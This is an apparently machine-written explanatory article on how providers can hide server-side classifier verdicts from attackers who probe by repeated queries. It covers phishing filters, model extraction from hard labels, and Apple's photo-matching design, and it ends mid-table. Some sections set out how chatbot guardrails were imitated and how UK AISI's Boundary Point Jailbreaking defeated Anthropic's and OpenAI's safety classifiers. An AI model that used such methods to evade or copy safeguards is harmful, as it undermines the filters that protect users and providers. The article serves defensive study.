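# Hiding a server's verdicts so that attackers cannot map its classifier by repeated queries

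## Two-stage checks and what an attacker can learn from a server's answers

Mail services, web browsers and photo storage services use classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "phishing" and "harmless", to protect users from bad material. Some of these systems classify in two stages. A small model on the user's device, the local check, classifies every input. A private model on the provider's servers, the server check, then classifies the inputs that the local check flags. Anyone who can see the server check's decisions can send it their own inputs and gradually work out how it classifies them.

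Google's Chrome browser checks for scam pages in two stages. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe how a language model on the device reads a suspicious page and extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose. Google's Safe Browsing service then combines those signals with other information about the site to reach a final verdict, and Chrome shows a warning if the page is probably a scam. The first stage runs on the device because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so it may vanish before a crawler finds it, and because a scam site can show crawlers a different page from the one human visitors see. Privacy is another reason. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, Chrome's standard setting sends extra data only when there is evidence of a security incident, such as a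 site failing a phishing check.

### An invented mail filter

Suppose a phone's mail app includes a small phishing model that gives each incoming message a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, the app forwards the message to the provider, whose much larger model classifies it as phishing or not. If the verdict is phishing, the app shows a notice in place of the message. Messages that score below 0.5 go straight to the inbox, without the app sending them to the larger model.

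Two kinds of attacker would want to learn how the larger model decides. One is a phisher trying to get a fake bank notice into inboxes, which is called evasion. The other is a saboteur who commits forgery, or the creation of a false match, by writing a harmless-looking paragraph that the filter takes for phishing. The saboteur gets a rival shop to print the paragraph in its newsletter as a customer review, so that the provider blocks the newsletter or bans the shop. Both attackers can install the app, open an account and send themselves mail. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives a similar example, in which a spammer studies a public mail filter by creating a dummy account and sending test messages to it.

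### Why the local check counts as known

The attacker has the app and therefore the model inside it. Chrome, for example, fetches an updated model for its phishing detector on start-up and periodically afterwards, according to *Safe Browsing* by Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, so attackers get updates as promptly as everybody else.

Researchers at Renmin University of China have twice shown how much work it takes to turn the file into a working attack. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered Chrome's older filter, which added up the weights of 2,130 scoring rules and treated a page as phishing if it scored 0.5 or more. Google had hashed the features in those rules, scrambling them one way to keep anyone from reading them. The researchers hashed candidate words and phrases from public text collections until they found matches.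 Within about twelve hours they had recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, enough to read 84.8% of the rules in full. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter. One page's score fell from 0.9986 to 0.4591 when they disguised four terms, using changes as small as making a singular word plural.

Liang and colleagues expected a deep neural network to resist this treatment, because nobody could trace its output back to a few readable features. Chrome later added a neural network that classifies a screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues copied the 3.05-megabyte network out of the browser's memory and rebuilt it in a form that let them compute how changing each pixel shifts the output. They didn't need to understand the network, because they could run it as often as they liked. They used these calculations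 to adjust 135 phishing pages that the network had caught. All 135 then passed, and ordinary users would have had trouble seeing the difference.

A provider could try harder to conceal its local model. But Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post about an image-matching function on Apple devices, points out that concealment undercuts any promise that outsiders can verify what the software does. The post concludes that without real efforts at concealment, we should assume attackers will eventually know the function. It is prudent to assume the same for the mail app.

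An attacker can study the server check only by sending queries and examining the responses. The check would still be partly useful if it were disclosed, since the provider may hold information about a sender's history that a phisher cannot easily fake. But if the model leaked, the phisher could test ten thousand drafts overnight on a laptop, and the provider would see none of them. As long as the model stays private, the phisher has to submit each draft to the provider and gets some kind of answer each time.

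### Verdict and outcome

The verdict is what the server check decides about one input, whether or not the provider tells anyone. The outcome is whatever the client can observe as a result, such as a notice, a missing message or a ban. In the mail filter as described, the notice appears moments after the verdict. The provider could instead drop a message without giving the sender any sign. It could also deliver the message and ban the account a week later, and an attacker who had sent 300 test messages that week would not know which one caused the ban.

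In Chrome, hours or days can pass between a visit to a phishing site and the site's appearance on Google's blocklist. For *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024), Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues built inert phishing sites, visited them in Chrome and waited for Google to add them to the blocklist, which several browsers share. In their April 2023 test, among sites that made no attempt to hide from crawlers, Google blocked none in the first 30 minutes, 10% within the first hour and 51% within seven days. Nothing suggests that Google meant this delay as a defence. Outsiders cannot see the server's side, so they cannot tell how much of the delay Google spent reaching a verdict and how much it spent publishing it.

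Researchers disagree about whether Chrome's immediate warning reflects a server verdict. Miao and colleagues write that the browser reports a page that scores above the local threshold to Google and blocks it if Google confirms. Pourmohamad and colleagues write that the browser shows the warning as soon as the local score passes the threshold and reports the page at the same time. An attacker can learn the server's verdict from the warning only if the browser waits for the server before showing it. Otherwise, the warning repeats what the attacker's own copy of the local check already shows. In Google's description of the 2025 scam feature, the browser waits.

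A source of answers that lets an attacker learn the verdict on inputs of the attacker's choice is a probing oracle. The mail app is one, and so is a public blocklist, though a slow one. How much an oracle gives away depends on what the client sees. From most to least, the possibilities are these:

1. A score. The app receives 0.93 or 0.71, and the phisher can tell that a change of wording helped even though the message is still over the line.
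2. A label. Every forwarded message comes back marked "phishing" or "harmless", with no hint of how close the call was.
3. The stage that blocked. A notice appears only on blocked messages and shows whether the phone or the server stopped them. Silence is then ambiguous, since the server check may have passed the message or never received it, but an attacker with a copy of the local check can often settle which.
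4. A delayed penalty. The account suffers eventually, for something.
5. Nothing. The attacker must then look for a side channel, an unintended signal such as response time.

A hard-label query returns only the decision, block or allow. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) uses this setting in its formal set-up, giving the attacker access to the decision function but not to the underlying score. If the server check computes a score $s(x)$ for a message $x$ and blocks when $s(x) \geq t$, a hard-label query reveals only whether $s(x)$ reaches $t$. The classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates the inputs it blocks from those it allows, and an attacker with only hard labels has to find it by noticing where the answer changes.

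Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, distinguish queries that the target classifier labels as bad, which they call flagged, from all others. A query is flagged based on the classifier's label alone, even if that label is wrong. If an indecency filter blocks a picture of a puppy by mistake, that query is flagged, while an indecent picture that the filter lets through is not. The mail example has two classifiers, so a message that the phone's model labels as phishing is locally flagged, and it becomes a flagged query against the server check only if the server check also labels it as phishing. The distinction matters because flagged queries can lose the attacker an account, while other queries have almost no consequences. The hard-label attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on an image classifier used roughly 300 to 10,000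 queries each, and at least half of each attack's queries were flagged.

### Who needs a map of the server check

Whether the phisher or the saboteur profits from probing depends on how the provider combines the two checks.

| Role of the server check | The app blocks a message if | An evader must pass | A forger must trip | Who gains from mapping the server check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only confirms local flags | both checks flag it | the local check | both checks | the forger |
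| Also examines unflagged mail, and either check can block | either check flags it | both checks | either check | the evader |
| Examines all mail and can overrule the local check | the server check flags it | the server check | the server check | both |

The mail filter as first described belongs in the top row. A phisher could get through by passing either check, but can practise on the local one at home. The server would matter to the phisher only if every rewording that got past the phone's model also spoiled the lure, and the experiments on Chrome suggest that this is uncommon. So when the server merely confirms local flags, keeping its check secret protects mainly against forgery.

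Apple's plan for finding known child abuse images included a second, independent image fingerprint on its servers to reject pictures that someone had doctored to match the first (Apple, 2021). Educated Guesswork adds that secrecy alone is not enough, because two pictures that share the first fingerprint must also be unlikely to share the second. If Apple computed the second fingerprint only from the first, every forgery that matched the first would also match the second, even though the two fingerprints would look quite different. A server model that the mail provider had trained to imitate the phone's model would presumably have a milder form of the same weakness.

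A notice that helps evaders tends to help forgers too, because both want the same information. Educated Guesswork's post *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* gives this as the main reason for not letting users identify flagged images. With that knowledge, some people could alter their pictures until they no longer matched, and others could send a victim innocent pictures that would match.

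Real systems do not always fit one row of the table. In the source code of Chromium (2020), the browser normally sends no report when its local model finds nothing wrong, but other events can trigger one. For users with Enhanced Protection switched on, these include a page asking to lock the keyboard, making the phone vibrate or copying text to the clipboard. An instruction from Google's lookup of the address can also force a report, whatever the local model found. An evader can read about the page behaviours in the public code and avoid them, but the code does not show which addresses the lookup will single out. Passing the local check therefore leaves the evader less safe than the top row suggests.

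### One message or the whole classifier

An attacker may want to find a single input that gets the desired verdict, or to rebuild the classifier. One input can be enough for a phisher, because a template that passes can be sent to a million addresses.

Nelson and colleagues make this goal precise. Let $x^A$ be the message that the attacker would most like to send, which the filter $f$ blocks, and let $A(x)$ measure how far a variant $x$ departs from it, for instance by the number of words changed. The minimal adversarial cost is the smallest departure that gets through:

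$$\mathrm{MAC}(f, A) = \inf \{A(x) : f \text{ allows } x\}.$$

The attacker accepts any allowed message whose cost is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times this minimum. Nelson and colleagues study classifiers for which either the blocked region or the allowed region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. When the cost is a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature, the attacker can find such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries. Finding one message takes fewer because the attacker needs to be certain only about that message and can remain ignorant of almost everything else the classifier does.

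The proof assumes a fixed classifier and an attacker who knows its features and can query any point. A neural mail filter will not in general have a convex region on either side, so the theorem does not cover it. The distinction still applies, so a measure that makes the server check infeasible to copy may leave it easy for a phisher to evade.

Rebuilding the classifier takes more work but is more useful to the attacker. It produces a surrogate, an approximation of the hidden model, on which the phisher can test every future campaign and the saboteur every future forgery without sending anything. The provider sees only the finished message. Preparing a message against a surrogate and then using it on the real classifier is called a transfer attack.

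### Rival answers

The mail provider can withhold or delay the outcome, so that an attacker sending test messages gets no answer, or gets one too late to connect it with a particular message. It can send false matches, verdicts or successes as decoys, so that an observer learns less from its responses. It can answer truthfully but make repeated testing harder by throttling accounts that send flagged queries, or by banning them so that the attacker has to pay for new ones. Or it can tell users what it decided and why, because people whose legitimate mail disappears deserve an explanation, and accept that attackers will read it too.

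Withholding the verdict or returning a false one works only while the true verdict does not leak through a side channel. Charging for flagged queries works only if the provider can link an attacker's probes when they are spread over many accounts.

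## How block-or-allow answers reveal a classifier

All of these defences target an attacker who picks an input, sends it to the server's check and sees whether the server blocks or allows it. Each reply carries at most one bit of information. How much an attacker can achieve with these replies depends mostly on the kind of classifier and on whether the attacker wants a copy of it or just one input that passes. Published query counts range from a few thousand to about a hundred billion, though a few hundred queries are enough to reveal a very simple classifier.

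### A linear filter in 640 queries

Suppose the mail provider's server describes each message by $d$ numbers, such as how many links it contains, and writes them as a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The server multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold $t$:

$$w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d \geq t.$$

The server uses a linear classifier with secret weights and a secret threshold. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and has one message, $a$, that the server allows.

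The attacker increases the first feature of $a$ and leaves the others alone. At some distance $\lambda_1$, the message crosses the decision boundary and the server starts to block it. To find $\lambda_1$ by binary search, the attacker takes an interval that must contain the crossing, queries its midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length. The attacker then returns to $a$ and repeats the search for each of the other $d - 1$ features.

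At each crossing the total equals $t$ exactly, so

$$w \cdot a + w_i\lambda_i = t, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad w_i = \frac{t - w \cdot a}{\lambda_i}.$$

The numerator is the same for every feature, so the weights are in the proportions $1/\lambda_1 : 1/\lambda_2 : \dots : 1/\lambda_d$. If a short move along a feature reaches the boundary, that feature has a large weight. The attacker can set the numerator to 1, which gives $w_i = 1/\lambda_i$ and $t = 1 + \sum_i a_i/\lambda_i$. These weights and this threshold may differ from the provider's by a common positive factor, but that doesn't change any verdict.

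Suppose the provider gives a message three points per link and one point per urgent phrase, and blocks it at 12 points. Starting from an empty message, the attacker finds that blocking begins at 4 links with no urgent phrases, or at 12 urgent phrases with no links. From these two results the attacker recovers a rule that blocks when links/4 + phrases/12 reaches 1, which is the provider's rule divided by 12.

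With 64 features and ten queries for each, the attacker has the whole classifier after about 640 queries. If each of the 64 crossings could lie in any of 1,024 places, there are $1024^{64} = 2^{640}$ possible combinations. No method could guarantee success with fewer than 640 queries, because $n$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ cases. If the server returned the margin $w \cdot x - t$, which is how far the total lies above or below the threshold, 65 queries would be enough, one for the starting message and one for each feature. Hiding the score therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many queries.

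The count depends on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker must be able to push every feature as far as the boundary, but a real message cannot contain a negative number of links. Every feature must have a nonzero weight, since changing a feature with zero weight would never change the verdict. The attacker must also know whether more of a feature makes a message look worse or better. An attacker who doesn't know this can find out with one extra query at the far end of each axis, which shows whether the crossing lies in that direction. This adds only 64 queries.

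If the search interval runs from 0 to 100, ten queries locate a crossing to within about 0.1. That error is 0.2% of a crossing at 50 but more than 2% of a crossing at 4. The heaviest weights have the lowest crossings, so the attacker estimates them least accurately without a few extra queries.

### Watermark detectors and spam filters

The idea predates online classifiers. In the 1990s, engineers working on copy protection hid faint patterns called watermarks in images. A correlation detector checks for a watermark by multiplying each pixel by the matching value in the secret pattern, adding the products and comparing the sum with a threshold. The detector is a linear classifier whose weights are the pattern. Someone who can run it at will can prepare an image that scores near the threshold, note which small changes flip the answer, use them to work out the pattern and then remove it.

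Linnartz and van Dijk studied this attack in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (1998) and cited earlier work by T. Kalker on estimating a watermark from a detector's answers. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges and traced the weakness to the attacker's unlimited access to the detector. A mail provider is better placed because it runs the server check itself and can count the queries.

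Lowd and Meek (2005) studied spam filters in *Adversarial Learning*. They introduced the minimal adversarial cost, which Nelson and colleagues later applied to convex classifiers, and asked how many queries an attacker needs to get close to that minimum.

For linear classifiers with continuous features, their algorithm does not need two of the assumptions above. It starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the verdict must have a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change gives the weight's sign. Finding this feature takes at most one query per feature. The algorithm then adjusts it until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary, backs off by one unit into the allowed region, and measures the other features from there. For each one, it first tries a very large step in both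 directions, and if neither changes the verdict, it treats the weight as zero. Otherwise it takes longer and longer steps until the verdict changes, then uses a binary search to estimate the weight, large or small, to within a chosen percentage.

Once an attacker knows the weights, evasion is easy. If the effort of altering a feature is proportional to the size of the alteration, the easiest way past the filter is to alter only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort. Reducing the total by the same amount through any other feature would take more effort.

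Many real spam filters, however, record only whether a word is present, so the attacker has no continuous range of values to search. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete here, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. If all word changes count equally, their algorithm can still find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a message that the filter allows and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still allows the result.

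They tried this on two linear filters (a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model) trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the recipients. The simulated spammer could add or disguise words from one of three lists, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of list and filter.

| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
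|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 |

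In more than half of the runs, the message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and it never needed more than 50% extra. The shorter word lists cut the number of queries roughly tenfold and added only a handful of changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually avoid this problem by starting from a different pair of messages. They had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that someone who knew the domain could succeed with far fewer queries.

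### Doing without the score

By the mid-2010s, several companies sold access to trained models by the query. Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked two such services, BigML and Amazon Machine Learning, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The services returned a confidence score with each label. For simple models, an attacker could treat each score as an equation in the unknown weights, collect enough equations and solve for the weights.

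An obvious remedy is to return only the label, so the researchers also examined what an attacker could do with labels alone. Lowd and Meek's method worked on linear models with two classes. It also worked on some models with curved boundaries, provided the attacker could convert inputs into a form in which the boundary is flat and back again. That conversion is not feasible for one of the most widely used kinds of these models. The researchers also tried a more general approach, which was to train a copy on the service's labels. One version used line searches to find points close to the boundary and trained on those. Another, based on active learning, used the current state of the copy to choose what to query next.

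*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that working from labels alone takes up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations. The extra queries are an obstacle if the provider limits them or charges much for them, but at a fraction of a cent each they may be only a nuisance.

Hiding scores may hinder evasion even less. A team led by Xu had used detectors' scores to get malicious PDFs past them, and had suggested that hiding the scores would stop such attacks. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) tested that suggestion. Its attacker emails malicious PDFs to their own account and sees only whether the mail service accepts or rejects each one. The attacker also has a program that alters PDFs at random and a sandbox, an isolated test machine, for checking whether an altered file still does harm. Each check took about 45 seconds on average.

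An attacker who sees only rejections cannot tell which file came closest to getting through. Dang and colleagues addressed this by counting alterations. If an attacker keeps altering a malicious file at random, the detector eventually accepts it and the malware inside eventually breaks. Let $r$ be the number of alterations before the detector accepts the file and $m$ the number before the malware stops working. The lower $r - m$ is, the closer the attempt came to success. With $r = 6$ and $m = 4$, the malware breaks two alterations too early. With $r = 3$ and $m = 5$, the file passes the detector after the third alteration and still works. The attacker can therefore build a graded score from yes-or-no answers alone and concentrate on the files with the lowest scores.

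This method, called EvadeHC, got all 500 malicious files past two detectors, PDFRATE and Hidost. It took up to 80 times less work than altering files at random until one passed. When Hidost was made stricter and the attacker was limited to 2,500 detector queries, EvadeHC still succeeded with 62% of the files, compared with 8% for random alteration.

EvadeHC also outperformed Xu's method, even though Xu's method had access to the scores. Dang and colleagues suggest this is because EvadeHC learns from the sandbox as well as from the detector, and because the scores of a detector that can be fooled are a poor guide to how malicious a file is. Withholding the score therefore did not protect as well as Xu's team had hoped. The cap on queries and the stricter threshold together did save more than a third of the files' intended victims.

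### Recovering the weights of a neural network

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so the search along the axes describes it only near the starting point. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extend the method to networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero if it is not. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network acts as a linear function, so the decision boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches.

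The attack reads the weights off those bends:

1. A binary search between two inputs with different labels finds a point on the boundary.
2. Further binary searches, one for each remaining input direction, measure the tilt of the flat piece around that point. This is the linear example again, on a small patch.
3. The attacker follows the piece until it bends, and measures the tilt on the far side. The edge where the two pieces meet lies on the surface at which one particular neuron switches.
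4. Edges that the same neuron produces in different places together determine that surface, and with it the neuron's weights up to a common factor.
5. The attacker still has to find out on which side of the surface the neuron is active. An active neuron passes changes on to later layers, so on that side the boundary tends to bend again sooner. The tendency is weak, and the attack takes a vote over many edges.

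With one layer recovered, the attacker can calculate what the next layer receives and begins again there.

The researchers demonstrated the parts of this attack on a network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons in four layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They usually recovered the weights to at least 18 binary digits. The best earlier attack from labels alone had handled networks with at most four neurons, and would have needed about $2^{256}$ steps on this one. The new attack's query count and computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

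The demonstration was a proof of concept, and it took some important shortcuts. The researchers calculated the tilts from the network's own weights, whereas a real attacker would have to search for them. They attacked each layer as if they had already recovered all the earlier ones perfectly. They also skipped sorting edges by neuron, which would have taken weeks if done naively. For a network with 3,072 inputs, a single tilt takes about 3,000 binary searches, and the later layers could require millions of bends with two tilts each, so the attack could need billions of searches. The attacker must also know the network's architecture and be able to submit any real numbers as input, and the network has to calculate at high precision.

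*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removed some of these shortcuts. It replaced the slow sorting step, sped up the extraction by several orders of magnitude and applied it to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Ito, Miura and Todo raised a more basic objection in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), that the number of queries is not always polynomial. Some neurons are active for almost every input. To measure such a neuron in the straightforward way, the attacker has to find inputs where it switches off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Even one such neuron can stop the attack unless the attacker recovers its weights some other way.

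The same three researchers carried out the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They copied networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, recovering every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 98.4% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the figure does not measure how often they agree on pictures of digits or clothes.

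The networks were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Attacking the four-layer networks took about 5 billion queries, and attacking the six-layer ones took about 106 billion. At a thousand queries a second, the larger attack would last more than three years.

A deployed server check is a much harder target. It may have millions or billions of parameters and an unpublished architecture, and it may not consist of fully connected ReLU layers. If it classifies text, an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount to see whether the verdict changes. The provider may also retrain it during the attack. A modern language model is far larger than a network with 96 hidden neurons. These obstacles make the published methods harder to apply, but they do not prove that extraction is impossible.

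### Approximate copies of chatbot guardrails

An attacker may settle for an approximate copy of a classifier. Chatbot providers use guardrails, filters that block or rewrite replies that break the provider's rules. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download, as their surrogate. The surrogate answered a prompt, the commercial chatbot scored the answer, and the researchers used the score to train the surrogate. They then generated new prompts similar to those on which the surrogate and the chatbot differed most. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees.

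Their attacker learned much more from each query than "block" or "allow", so the $85 is not the price of a copy made from hard labels alone. An outsider also cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from a separate filter or from the chatbot's own training. The surrogate learned to imitate the combined behaviour of the two.

The rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. A high rate means that the surrogate and the chatbot choose mostly the same answers. Two chatbots from unrelated companies might do that too, and chatbots that agree on an ethical question may still differ on whether to block a particular message.

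The surrogates seem to match their originals less closely on the other measurements. Yao and colleagues used an automatic rater, LlamaGuard, to score the toxicity of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.025 and those of its surrogate 0.201. For DeepSeek the scores were 0.114 and 0.277, and for Qwen3 0.054 and 0.294. The gaps were smaller on a second set of prompts, which tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a chatbot's input. With GPT-4o as the rater, ChatGPT scored 0.528 on these prompts and its surrogate 0.470. Yao and colleagues count a lower score as better, but a surrogate that is safer than its original is also an inexact copy. When tested on telling malicious prompts from benign ones, the surrogates caught between 73.5% and 85% of the malicious ones.

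Even a surrogate that agrees with the original on nearly all test prompts may mislead an attacker, because the attacker is interested in the exceptions. Imagine that a phisher has a surrogate of the mail provider's server check and 1,000 drafts to try on it:

| | Server blocks | Server allows |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate blocks | 940 | 20 |
| Surrogate allows | 30 | 10 |

The surrogate and the server agree on 950 of the 1,000 drafts, or 95%. But the phisher will send only the 40 drafts that the surrogate allows, and the server blocks 30 of those, so the surrogate is wrong about 75% of the drafts the phisher will send.

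The surrogate would still be useful to an attacker, because 25% of the drafts it allows get past the server, compared with 3% of drafts picked at random. Only transfer attacks on the real system can show how useful a surrogate is, and Yao and colleagues did not report any. They use "transferability" to mean how well a surrogate trained on one set of prompts does on the other set.

The paper proposes three countermeasures. A provider could monitor queries and replies for patterns that suggest probing. It could withhold or blur its replies to suspicious or high-risk queries, so that an attacker has less to train on. Or it could keep changing its rules, so that the attacker's surrogate goes out of date. The paper contains no experiments on these countermeasures, and the third would presumably also make the service less predictable for ordinary users.

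### One hole in a deployed classifier

Most people trying to evade a classifier have no use for a copy of it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper describes an automated search whose only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each input. The search defeated two of the strongest classifiers then in use. One was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human testers had fully defeated only once in more than 3,700 hours of attempts. Defeating it took the search about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The other was the classifier that screens what users send to OpenAI's GPT-5. Defeating that one took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210. In both cases, the resulting attack also worked on harmful questions not used in the search.

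UK AISI did this without copying either classifier. Copying is far more expensive. At the price per query that UK AISI paid in the Anthropic test, the 106 billion queries that Ito and colleagues needed to copy a network of 96 hidden neurons would have cost about $53 million. Nelson and colleagues proved a similar contrast for convex classifiers, but their theorem does not cover neural ones like these.

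The attack also takes more effort than the money spent on it would suggest. UK AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. UK AISI withheld some details and told both companies before publishing. Both have since developed specific countermeasures.

UK AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned. The $330 and $210 figures therefore exclude the cost of replacing banned accounts, which an ordinary attacker would also have to pay. UK AISI did not measure how many accounts such an attacker would need.

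## The case for telling the client nothing, or telling it late

An attacker who gets no answers cannot search. The 640 queries that reveal the linear mail filter work because each reply halves the number of rules the provider might be using. If the provider sends nothing back, all $2^{640}$ possibilities remain open, however many messages the attacker sends. EvadeHC fails too, because it has to know at which alteration the detector's verdict changed.

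Let $V$ be the verdict on a message and $O$ everything the attacker can observe afterwards. The provider wants

$$P(O \mid V = \text{block}) = P(O \mid V = \text{allow}).$$

If the attacker observes the same thing whatever the verdict, for every message they might send, their observations contain no information about the verdicts. They then cannot learn the verdicts however much they spend on queries. Throttling and bans only make verdicts more expensive to learn, so an attacker with enough money can still learn them.

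The attacker can still send messages blindly. If the server allows 3% of drafts, a phisher who sends 1,000 different ones gets about 30 through, but cannot tell which 30 to send a million copies of. The attacker can also still use a transfer attack prepared on another model.

### Apple's photo-matching design

Apple published the most detailed design of this kind, a plan to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos that people store in iCloud, its online storage service. Apple announced the plan in August 2021, postponed it within weeks and later scrapped it, according to dated notes in *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. Because Apple never deployed the design, it never faced real attackers.

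A function called NeuralHash turns each picture into a short fingerprint, or hash, that stays the same if someone crops or resizes the picture. Child-safety organisations supply the hashes of known abuse images, and Apple wants to know which of a user's photos have a hash on that list. This is a form of private set intersection, in which two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' blog post *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) lists "server-only output" among the requirements, meaning that only Apple gets the result. To meet this requirement, Apple publishes the same scrambled list to everyone and never replies to the messages the phone sends for each photo it uploads.

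In *The Apple PSI System* (2021), Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues describe a design that hides from the client how many of its photos matched. A client that could see this number could add test items, check whether the number changed, and so extract the server's list.

The phone has to do part of the matching itself without finding out the result. The method uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the product. Apple chooses a secret number $\alpha$ and publishes $L = \alpha G$, where $G$ is a fixed public point. A function $H$ converts each picture hash into a point. For every hash $x$ on its list, Apple stores $\alpha H(x)$ in a table cell whose position depends on $x$. It fills the empty cells with random points. Without $\alpha$, an outsider cannot tell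 the real entries from the filler, so Apple can put the table on every iPhone.

When someone uploads a photo with hash $y$, the phone looks in the cell for $y$ and finds a point $P$. If the photo is on the list, $P = \alpha H(y)$. If not, $P$ has nothing to do with $y$. The phone picks two random numbers, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and computes

$$Q = \beta H(y) + \gamma G, \qquad S = \beta P + \gamma L.$$

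It turns $S$ into an encryption key, locks some data about the photo with that key, and uploads the locked data together with $Q$. Apple calls the package a safety voucher. Apple then multiplies $Q$ by its secret number. If the photo is on the list,

$$\alpha Q = \beta\,\alpha H(y) + \gamma\,\alpha G = \beta P + \gamma L = S,$$

and Apple has the key. If the photo is not on the list, $\alpha Q$ differs from $S$ and the voucher stays locked. The phone does the same arithmetic in both cases. (In the full design each hash has two possible cells, and the phone repeats the calculation for both.)

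Bhowmick and colleagues prove that even a client running altered software learns nothing about the list except its length. They make a standard assumption about elliptic curves and treat $H$ as a perfectly random function. In the invented mail filter, the phone's owner can read the local score out of the app, whereas Apple's design hides the result of the step that runs on the phone. An attacker who takes the software apart gets NeuralHash, but not the list its hashes are compared with.

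### From a match to a closed account

A match opens only the outer layer of a voucher. This reveals one share of a second key, which is different for each account and unlocks the data about that account's photos. The design splits this key using threshold secret sharing. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains the technique with the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten. Any ten shares are enough to rebuild the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it.

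Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, which an account had to exceed before anyone could see its pictures. The company chose the number to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. In tests on 100 million ordinary photographs, NeuralHash produced three false matches, but Apple assumed a rate about 30 times worse, one in a million. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photos would contain 0.1 false matches on average, so 30 leaves a wide margin. A useful side effect of the threshold is that a handful of test pictures cannot trigger a review.

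Apple's server would set aside the non-matching vouchers as they arrived and process the rest once per period, which Bhowmick and colleagues suggest could be "say, once a week". Once an account exceeded the threshold, Apple could open its matching vouchers, each containing a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple would then check those copies with a second perceptual hash, computed only on its servers, and human reviewers would look at any that matched again. If they saw abuse images, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that works with the police. The account's owner could appeal.

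| Step | What the account's owner can learn | What Apple can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apple puts the scrambled list on every phone | The length of the list | Nothing |
| The phone uploads a photo with its voucher | Nothing | Whether the photo can be ruled out as a match |
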